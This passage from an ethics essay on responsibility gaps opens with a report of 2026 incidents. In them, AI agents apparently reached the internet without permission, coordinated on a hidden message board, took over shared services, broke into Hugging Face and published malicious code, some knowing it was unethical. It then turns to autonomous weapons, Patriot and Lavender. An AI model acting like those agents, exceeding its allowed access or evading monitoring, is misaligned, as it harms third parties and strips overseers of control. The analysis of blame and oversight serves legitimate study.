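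Other behaviour is harder to derive from anything a programmer specified. Some agents took steps that would probably make them fail their own tasks, in order to gather information for the others. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. If so, the aim of helping other agents still came from OpenAI's choices, although OpenAI had not specified it and it did not serve any aim that OpenAI had specified. Samuel's view is still useful for identifying the people to question.

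The agents may seem better candidates for blame than the chess robot. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and joined anyway, though a few refused. When Anthropic reran parts of one break-in with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model involved, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often, which is some evidence that it responds to reasons. But Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious code, stopped only when the evidence that its target was real became unambiguous. Blaming the agents would not clear OpenAI or Anthropic, just as HAL's guilt did not clear the people who sent it.

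### Whether the companies had warning

OpenAI had several warnings. On 8 May an agent in training tried to reach the internet without permission and failed. By 26 May others had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a security test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July security staff discovered that someone had taken over a service the agents shared. They repaired it and testing resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

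On the looser view of foresight, under which only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, because by 7 July it had evidence that its agents would reach the internet without permission and take over a computer system. Nobody could have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident", and the number of agents that joined may have surprised everyone.

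OpenAI replies that the leaders who handled the events of 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. This may partly excuse those leaders, but it excuses the company much less, because the internal team had seen such messages in May, as had the staff who answered the alarm in June. This is the problem of many hands again, within a single organisation. If a company could escape blame because its decision-makers lacked information that other staff had, it would have a reason to keep its departments from talking to each other.

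The case against Anthropic is weaker but still substantial. It had described milder forms of reckless and biased reasoning in its reports on earlier models. In April it had frozen changes to its training environments and then found problems, including misconfigurations, in more than a tenth of those environments. So it had reason to think that a model might behave recklessly and that a test might be set up wrongly, yet it relied largely on the set-up to contain the models.

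Later break-ins cannot turn an unforeseeable first one into negligence, because blame for the first depends on what people could have known at the time. Nor can a company learn from an earlier break-in it has not noticed. The Medicare breach came three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered the breach only in August. Likewise, Claude's break-in in January could not have alerted Anthropic in April. However, a company that could have read its records and did not is partly at fault for its ignorance, much like John, who threw away the booklet for the treadmill.

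Once a company does know, the rarity of a failure is little comfort. Anthropic's first review found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If it ran as many tests again under the same conditions, and each carried that risk independently, it should expect about six more. The chance of none at all would be roughly

(1 − 6/141,006)^141,006 ≈ 0.0025

or one in 400. The real runs were not independent, because four of the six came from the same test, so this is only a rough guide. Anthropic now has a more worrying figure as well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. It says it does not know how well this predicts behaviour in the real world, but it could hardly call another such attack unforeseeable.

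The same applies to companies that have had no break-in. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argued that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical", though they did not establish an industry pattern. METR has since counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

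### How far to limit the blame

Anthropic's report contains a serious argument for restraint in assigning blame. Developers test a model before release because they do not yet know what it can do, and a test with every safeguard switched on would not show this. Anthropic also wrote in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", in which engineers study a failure without looking for a culprit, so that people will admit their mistakes. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching for them, and the first two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Fewer companies will search if they are punished for what they find and could have escaped punishment by not looking.

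This is a good reason to be lenient with companies that disclose break-ins promptly, and the Australian government expects to give those that report in time some protection from penalties. It is a much weaker excuse for the break-ins themselves. A laboratory has to handle dangerous viruses to study them, which is why it checks the seals on its doors. The argument also doesn't apply to the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was not testing whether the agent could hack.

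*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that the person in charge of an AI agent is strictly answerable for what it does, meaning that she must explain its actions even if she was not careless. Approving each of an agent's thousands of steps would defeat the purpose of using it, so she has to set its limits beforehand and inspect its records afterwards. The paper holds her answerable because she had this earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, OpenAI owed Australia an explanation as soon as it found the breach, even if it had not yet worked out whether anyone was to blame. If Matthias's responsibility gap exists here, it would apply only to blame, since OpenAI would still owe the explanation.

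They also list the places where such oversight can fail, including specification, compliance and inspection. Anthropic's tests failed at specification because the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed at compliance, since they recognised they were exceeding their task. Inspection failed at both companies, which took weeks or months to find some of the break-ins in their own records.

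An explanation is worth more if someone outside the company can check it. The NTSB studied Uber's recordings after the crash in Tempe, but OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by METR and Redwood and could redact non-public information. The investigators, whom OpenAI did not pay, said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. Yet they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside their remit. The warnings of May and June, which matter most in judging negligence, are therefore known mainly from OpenAI's own account. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic's broader agreement with METR gives the investigators transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and lets employees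 share confidential information with them.

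## Sparrow's autonomous bomber that kills surrendering soldiers

The AI agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026 were trying to pass tests or find data, and they killed nobody. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) had already asked who would be to blame if an army sent a machine with aims of its own into battle and it committed a massacre. He concluded that nobody would be, and that armies should therefore not use such machines.

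### The massacre and the argument

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence finds a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It deliberately bombs them, knowing that they have surrendered and what the bomb will do. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wants to frighten the troops who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft itself made the decision.

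Sparrow was not complaining about the weapons of 2007. He thought that a missile that finds its own way to a target raises no moral question that other long-range weapons don't. His bomber learns from experience and revises its own beliefs, so it acts for reasons, but its makers cannot always predict what it will do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
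2. We cannot fairly hold the bomber's programmers responsible for the massacre.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander who sent the bomber responsible either.
4. We cannot hold the bomber responsible, because we cannot punish it.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends step 1 mainly by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he says, we treat them "like vermin". Their families are entitled to know who is responsible for the killing and why it was done. He also makes a practical argument that nobody can prosecute war crimes without finding the culprits. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war. He objects to weapons that *typically* kill without anyone being responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

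Sparrow excuses the programmers for two reasons. They may have warned the air force that the bomber sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the air force accepted that risk by using it. And a machine that learns may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is harder to excuse, because armies already hold officers responsible when shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But the bomber, unlike a shell, chooses whom it hits. Orders influence that choice without determining it, and he thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to punish an officer for what the machine chose.

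The remaining candidate for blame is the bomber itself. Sparrow thinks that anyone we hold responsible must be a fit subject for punishment, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would satisfy a victim's family unless the robot really suffered. A mechanical problem, such as gears short of oil, would not be enough. Suppose we punished the robot and then discovered that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. Sparrow thinks we had really punished the robot only if we then felt that we had seriously wronged it. If a robot could suffer like that, we would have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's, and the army would lose its main reason for sending robots instead of people.

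Sparrow's account allows us to blame dead generals, because he requires only that punishing the offender would make sense, not that anybody can still do it. A bigger difficulty is that his bomber is supposed to know exactly what it is doing. If it also understands why killing prisoners is wrong, it may deserve blame for the same reasons as HAL, whether or not it can suffer. Step 4 is most defensible for a machine that knows the soldiers have surrendered but has no idea why that matters.

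### Child soldiers

Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier. A boy with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, yet he is too young to understand fully what it means to kill. He is independent enough to excuse the adult who sent him but too immature to take the blame himself. This problem would remain even if children were reliable, and Sparrow points out that a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects machines to reach the boy's position and remain there for the foreseeable future.

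In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller argue that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries for decades. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They accept that a child's crime can leave nobody fully responsible. When two ten-year-old boys killed a toddler in England in 1993, the boys' parents were not to blame if they could not have foreseen it. Unlike Kony, those parents had not armed children and sent them into battle.

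Kony wanted the children to commit atrocities, whereas an ordinary commander would be horrified by what the bomber did. Simpson and Müller therefore add the example of someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets her drive alone. If she crashes, he is responsible because he was negligent, even though he meant no harm. This seems right, but the comparison fails once the learner passes her test, because she is then responsible for her own driving. A bomber cannot be responsible for anything even after it passes its tests, so the people who tested and launched it must remain responsible for what it does.

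### A risk that nobody is to blame for

Simpson and Müller also reject step 1, if it means that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. They would regulate weapons as we regulate bridges. If engineers build a weapon badly, or a commander uses it in conditions it was not designed for, they are to blame for the resulting deaths. But if everybody does what they should and the weapon still kills a civilian, perhaps nobody is to blame. They compare the weapon to a malaria drug that makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. The company is responsible for selling the drug and may owe those patients compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug is worth having.

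Unlike patients, who choose to take the drug, civilians do not choose to live under robot bombers. An army that replaces its soldiers with robots might be protecting itself by putting those civilians at greater risk. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously and answer it with figures partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose that each of 20 million people has a one in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can change that risk in one of two ways.

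| | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| First policy | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Second policy | none for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The first policy saves 29 lives but makes a million people five times as likely to die, and those people could reasonably complain. The second benefits some people more than others but puts nobody in greater danger. Simpson and Müller think robot weapons could be like the second policy, because the army's own soldiers would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less than they do from human soldiers. Simpson and Müller would permit a robot only if it meets this condition and its makers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows. They think some robots would meet both conditions, most obviously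 under water, in air combat and in other places with few civilians.

This answer is good as long as the army would have fought the same war without robots. Suppose robots halve the danger to civilians in each war, but a government fights three wars instead of one because none of its soldiers die. The total risk to civilians is one and a half times what it was. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious but do not try to answer it. Average risk can also fall while it rises for some groups, such as farmers whose long tools look like rifles from the air.

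Their answer to the appeal to respect is weaker. They expect people to get used to robots, as people did with self-checkouts, and then to find being killed by a robot no more insulting than being killed by artillery. But people can also get used to treating one another badly. For example, armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most governments agreed to ban them.

### What the commander controls

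Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, attacks step 3 with a definition of control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a compound therefore controls whether the compound is bombed.

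If she tells the drone to patrol a region and attack any legitimate target it finds, she does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances it would have attacked another target, or none. But Himmelreich argues that she does control whether the drone is on patrol, and so whether anybody faces the risk of being bombed. He compares her to a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for the death.

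A commander with good intentions is more like the head of a mountain rescue team in another of Himmelreich's examples. She sends her rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. She has to answer for taking the risk, even if she was right to take it. Whether she is also to blame depends on things like what evidence she had and whether she was reckless.

Himmelreich's drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, whereas Sparrow's bomber kills them knowingly. The commander has much the same control in both cases, because she can prevent the bombing by keeping the aircraft on the ground. But her knowledge of the risk could differ greatly. Every officer should expect a target-recognition system to make mistakes, but she may have had no reason to expect Sparrow's bomber to murder prisoners to avoid having to guard them.

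Sparrow suggests in an endnote that the bomber's motives could come from objectives its programmers gave it, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. Killing prisoners serves both. Anyone who set such objectives without a rule against killing prisoners made the same mistake as the designers of Wiener's war game, whose scoring rule ignored the cities. This weakens step 2, because those programmers could probably have foreseen this kind of atrocity, even without predicting this particular one.

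If the commander has heard about the danger, its rarity is a poor excuse. Suppose tests show that the bomber kills prisoners on one mission in 1,000, and she sends it on 400 missions. The chance of at least one massacre is

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. She is less guilty than an officer who orders a massacre, but she can hardly say that it was out of her control. If a general gave her no choice about using the bomber, much of the blame moves up to him.

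### Command responsibility

Courts already convict officers for crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if she had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know that they had committed it or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or punish them. An officer who could not have known about a crime is not guilty under this doctrine, although a United States Army regulation that Himmelreich quotes makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do".

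The doctrine of command responsibility undermines Sparrow's claim that a subordinate's independence excuses the superior. Human soldiers choose their own actions at least as freely as the bomber does, and courts still ask what their officer knew and could have prevented. If the bomber kills surrendering soldiers and the commander sends out an identical one the next day, she has no excuse for the second massacre.

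In law, though, the doctrine does not fit machines very well. It requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a bomber without a guilty mind may not be able to commit one. The commander also cannot punish the bomber, though she can ground it and order an investigation. A prosecutor might have to charge her with her own recklessness instead. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post by John Danaher, discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might apply. If none of them did, a commander who was morally to blame might escape conviction, but that would not remove her blame.

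### Robillard's two alternatives

Michael Robillard thinks Sparrow's bomber is impossible. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he called it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. He restates the argument in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025). If the weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and we would have to take its rights or interests into account. If it doesn't, its behaviour is just the product of many human decisions, and the people who designed and used it are responsible. He concludes that there is no responsibility gap in either case.

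Robillard thinks the second alternative is true of every machine, however sophisticated. This resembles Samuel's view that a program's intentions come from its programmer. Robillard also worries that talk of a gap will encourage designers to think they are not to blame.

The first half of Robillard's argument does not account for children, who make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, similarly argues that some machines are agents, and even moral agents in a functional sense, without being full moral agents like us. As for the second half, if a machine decides nothing, we should look for the people behind it, but it may be that none of them could have known what would happen. Robillard accepts that there are accidents for which no one is responsible. So his argument shows that people cannot escape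 blame by blaming the machine, but not that there will always be someone to blame.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed designing robots to prevent such a massacre. His 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* describes a component called the ethical governor, which checks each attack the robot decides on before the weapon can fire. The governor allows an attack only if an order requires it, no rule of war or rule of engagement forbids it, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain.

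This would work better on Sparrow's bomber, which kills deliberately, than on Himmelreich's drone, which acts by mistake. Sparrow's bomber detects that the soldiers have surrendered, so a rule against attacking people who surrender would stop it, provided that learning could not alter the rule. In Wiener's terms, the rule has to be a constraint, not a preference. If the designers could have installed such a rule and didn't, they have a poor excuse for the massacre.

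The governor cannot stop Himmelreich's drone, because it relies on the same sensors and classifications as the rest of the machine. A rule that protects people who surrender is useless if the drone mistakes a white flag for a rifle. In *Robots at war* (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2019), a critic imagines a child in a war zone who dies because she points her ice cream at a robot to offer it some. The rule about excessive harm is also hard to program, because someone must decide how many civilian lives a particular bridge is worth. The programmer can enter a number, but then she, or whoever gave her the number, has made that decision.

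Arkin's other component, the responsibility advisor, shows the commander before a mission what she is authorising the robot to do and records that she accepts responsibility. It also records who is responsible if an operator overrides the governor. These records would be very useful to an investigator because they make clear who gave which permission. But signing gives the commander no new knowledge or control. If the manufacturer hid a defect from her, blaming her would be just as unfair as if she hadn't signed.

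### Accepting responsibility as a gamble

Some philosophers think that accepting responsibility can do more than this. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person accept responsibility in advance for what the machines do, a "blank check" signed in return for the prestige of high office. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call their version a moral gambit. The people who design, build or deploy an autonomous weapon believe and hope that it will behave as they intend. They know they cannot rule out unintended behavior, and they accept moral responsibility for that too.

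A person who knowingly takes this gamble is more than a volunteer scapegoat, because we can criticise her for taking it. But how much we can criticise her depends on the odds and on what she did to improve them. She is also gambling with other people's lives, and the surrendering soldiers gain nothing from her willingness to take the blame. Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, so they do not defend Sparrow's bomber.

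### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent defenders of autonomous weapons say more about the limits a commander sets before launch. Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can remain under meaningful human control even if nobody can contact it after launch. He compares it to a thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. Wood says the owner was in control of the thermostat throughout but forgot about his colleague.

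A commander might similarly restrict a weapon to armoured vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours at night. She could not say which vehicles it would destroy, but she would know what sort of thing it could attack and where. Wood calls a weapon used this way an extension of the commander's will. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) likewise proposes that commanders give "advance control directives". Miller argues that even a self-learning weapon may be acceptable under some restrictions.

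Such limits would have saved Sparrow's soldiers if they were on foot, but not a tank crew trying to surrender. Wood also assumes that the machines are not agents and that the people who use them act in good faith. So he mostly defends weapons that Sparrow would have compared to artillery. Sparrow's bomber chooses its own ends, and a commander who launched it would be hoping that its ends matched her own.

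*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the military institute DKI APCSS, defends AI in war by comparing it with human soldiers, whose decisions under stress have always been opaque. A machine can record what information it considered and which options it rejected, and such a record "provides the evidence required to hold [commanders] to account". It would be particularly valuable after a massacre, when a human pilot might lie or misremember. But a record of the bomber's reasoning helps to convict the commander only if she could have foreseen that it might reason that way. DKI APCSS itself identifies insufficient predictability as the real ethical problem.

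### Whether the argument survives

Sparrow's argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that the commander is not to blame, and usually she will be. If the programmers warn the air force about a danger, the warning that excuses them counts against a commander who ignores it. If the machine cannot be blamed, that is a reason to look harder at the people who sent it. A commander who knows from tests that the bomber might kill prisoners is responsible for taking that risk, and launching the bomber is reckless if nobody has tested it.

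The commander would be innocent if thorough tests had given her good reason to trust the bomber and it then did something nobody could have imagined. That would be a real gap in blame. Step 1 requires such gaps to be typical of the weapon, but they could hardly be, because everyone would know about the danger after the first massacre. The soldiers' families would still be entitled to an explanation. Sparrow's reasons for step 1 are partly about this entitlement, but a commander can owe the families an explanation without being to blame.

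Sparrow is right that something would be missing even then. If the bomber kills prisoners, there may be no murderer, only an officer who took too great a risk, and her punishment should be lighter than that of a pilot who murdered them. This is a reason to forbid weapons whose conduct nobody can test or limit, including the bomber he described, but a weak reason to forbid one that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of ocean. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) himself argued that the case for autonomous targeting in specific, restricted settings was stronger than its critics had usually admitted.

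## Patriot and Lavender: people who approve what a weapon system proposes

Sparrow's bomber chose its own targets. Even if a person has to approve every attack, there may be no one to blame for a mistaken one, because the person can approve it without knowing that it is a mistake and without any real chance of finding out. This happened to crews of the American Patriot missile system in 2003 and, according to Israeli intelligence officers, to people who used a program called Lavender in Gaza twenty years later.

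### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners have long demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons, often without explaining what it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply a theory of it. They argue that having a person present is not enough, since she may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They start from guidance control, the idea that people control what they do through a process that responds to reasons, and count the machine as part of that process. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

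A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by relying on the snow in most of the wolf photographs. Suppose that 95 of 100 wolves and 5 of 100 huskies are standing in snow. A program that answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow, and "husky" otherwise, gets 190 of the 200 right, but if someone then photographs all the huskies in snow, it gets every husky wrong.

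A good score is therefore not enough. We also have to ask what the system would do if the facts were different, a test that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Would the system report children at a target if there were any, and report none if there were none? If the children gave the commander a reason to call off the attack, would the system's behaviour change to match?

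Tracing requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame her for its effects. She need not be in control at the moment of harm, because responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as it did for the driver with epilepsy who knew the risk and chose to drive.

The same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here, even though everyone means well.

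Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens, which some critics of autonomous weapons demand. Meeting both conditions also does not make a weapon's use right. A commander who does not care about civilians, and so knowingly sends a weapon that cannot recognise them, may meet both conditions, and she is to blame because she has control.

### The Tornado

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. It follows fixed rules and does not learn. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to MIT Technology Review, operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen.

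On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, as the aircraft began its descent. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

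The computer classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they answered a coded radio request for identification. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The computer's description of an enemy missile covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

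The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

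The battery interrogated the Tornado and got no reply. But the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one reason to classify the object as a missile. The crew therefore learned little beyond what the icon already showed, because a useful check needs information that the machine has not already used.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, describes how this precaution failed. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted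 to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The official summary differs from Hawley's account, in which the officer gave the decisive order without realising what it would do. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each site's report made the others more confident, and the command centre intentionally ordered the launch of two missiles.

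The match between the batteries' reports was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a battery reports a false missile once in 1,000 observations. If two batteries' errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million. But if the same interference causes the errors in both, both may be wrong once in 1,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence. An operator who does not know why the reports match cannot tell which case applies.

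### Who was blamed

The American investigation of the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had not been negligent and had fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense". Nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The American account stressed the faulty transponder, while the British inquiry also listed Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

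Hawley reports that, in the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the order, for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. US Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was justified. The pilot's father, who had also flown in combat, told reporters that he did not hold the "young men" responsible.

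It seems right to excuse the soldiers who shot down the Tornado. They had a minute to act, they believed a missile was coming at them, and their army had taught them to trust the icon. Punishing the officer in the second case would have made him a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system he barely controlled. But others may still have been to blame. In 1992 Hawley had written a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and he had urged the Army, without success, to be cautious with Patriot's automatic mode. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF", the American name for the invasion.

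Patriot failed the tracking condition much as the wolf program did. The crew wanted to shoot enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but the computer responded to a way of flying and a missing reply, both of which could also be true of a friendly aircraft. Tracing is harder to judge. Hawley understood the machine but did not command it, and the officers who commanded it overrated it, which is close to the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined. But their definition requires only that someone be in a position to understand. Senior officers were in that position, because they employed people who had warned them. So the blame for both shootdowns traces mainly to whoever heard the warnings and did not change the training or the automatic mode.

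### Why people trust the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot had faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With such a ratio, even an excellent classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose that it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes a friendly flight for a missile only once in 10,000. It will then raise about four false alarms, and

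4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31

so nearly a third of its alarms will be false. A crew who had heard that the machine was right 99.99 per cent of the time would probably not expect this. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 actual engagements were mistakes, or 18 per cent.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer that usually prompted them when something needed attention. When it failed to do so, they missed 41 per cent of the events, while students without a computer missed 3 per cent. When the computer gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, the students using it followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time.

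Experts do better, but they still do not do well. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
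| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the advice was good. A hospital that looked only at those cases would think its beginners were as good as its experts, and would not discover the difference until the machine failed. Neither experiment involved weapons, and the rates would surely differ for a crew under threat. But a person's approval is needed only when the machine is wrong, and the experiments show how little it may add in those cases.

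More practice and better information would help. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, and the Army Research Laboratory also recommended more expert teams, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. A general had asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", but Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect this of anybody. He says an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. He still defends automatic fire against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who insisted on checking everything.

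Changing the surroundings instead of the machine or its crew can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. In such a corridor, a Tornado's safety would have depended less on a Patriot crew's judgment in a single minute.

### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a machine-learning program that the army used after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The program had learned the characteristics of known militants, and it scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. At one point it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they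 spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had earlier checked a sample by hand and found that about 10 per cent of the people marked had only a loose connection with the armed groups, or none.

If that rate held for the whole list, the program wrongly marked

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

This is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and an attack on one man at home could also kill his family. At twenty seconds per person, one officer could have approved the entire list of 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If each person had taken an hour to check, 20 officers would have needed 231 days.

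The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. A week later the Guardian reported on a 2023 recording in which an officer who led data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known ones. He added that people made the final decisions. The recording is good evidence against the claim that the army used no such system, but it doesn't confirm the 20 seconds or the 10 per cent. Anonymous officers are still the only source for those figures.

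If those officers are right, Lavender had the wolf program's fault. According to +972, it sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who had acquired a militant's old phone, because their communications looked similar. Checking the target's sex could catch only the women among those wrongly marked. If 100 of the 3,700 were women, the check would have left 3,600 men. The officer could not learn from it whether a man was a militant, so he approved the killing without control over whether it was a mistake. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes the general danger that operators keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or dissent.

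Yet the officer has a weaker excuse than the Patriot crew. An incoming missile would have set their time limit, whereas the army chose his, and taking an hour would not have put his life in immediate danger. If he knew about the error rate, he should have expected about ten mistakes in every 100 names he approved. He might have been punished for refusing, which would reduce his blame, but he could hardly say he believed the list was accurate.

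His superiors deserve more blame. According to +972, people in the army measured the program's errors and then allowed its use with a 20-second check. Those who made that decision knew what the program could do and must have known they would have to answer for it. They meet the tracing condition, so there is no responsibility gap, even though the program learned its own rule and may have been hard to explain.

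### Whose reasons count

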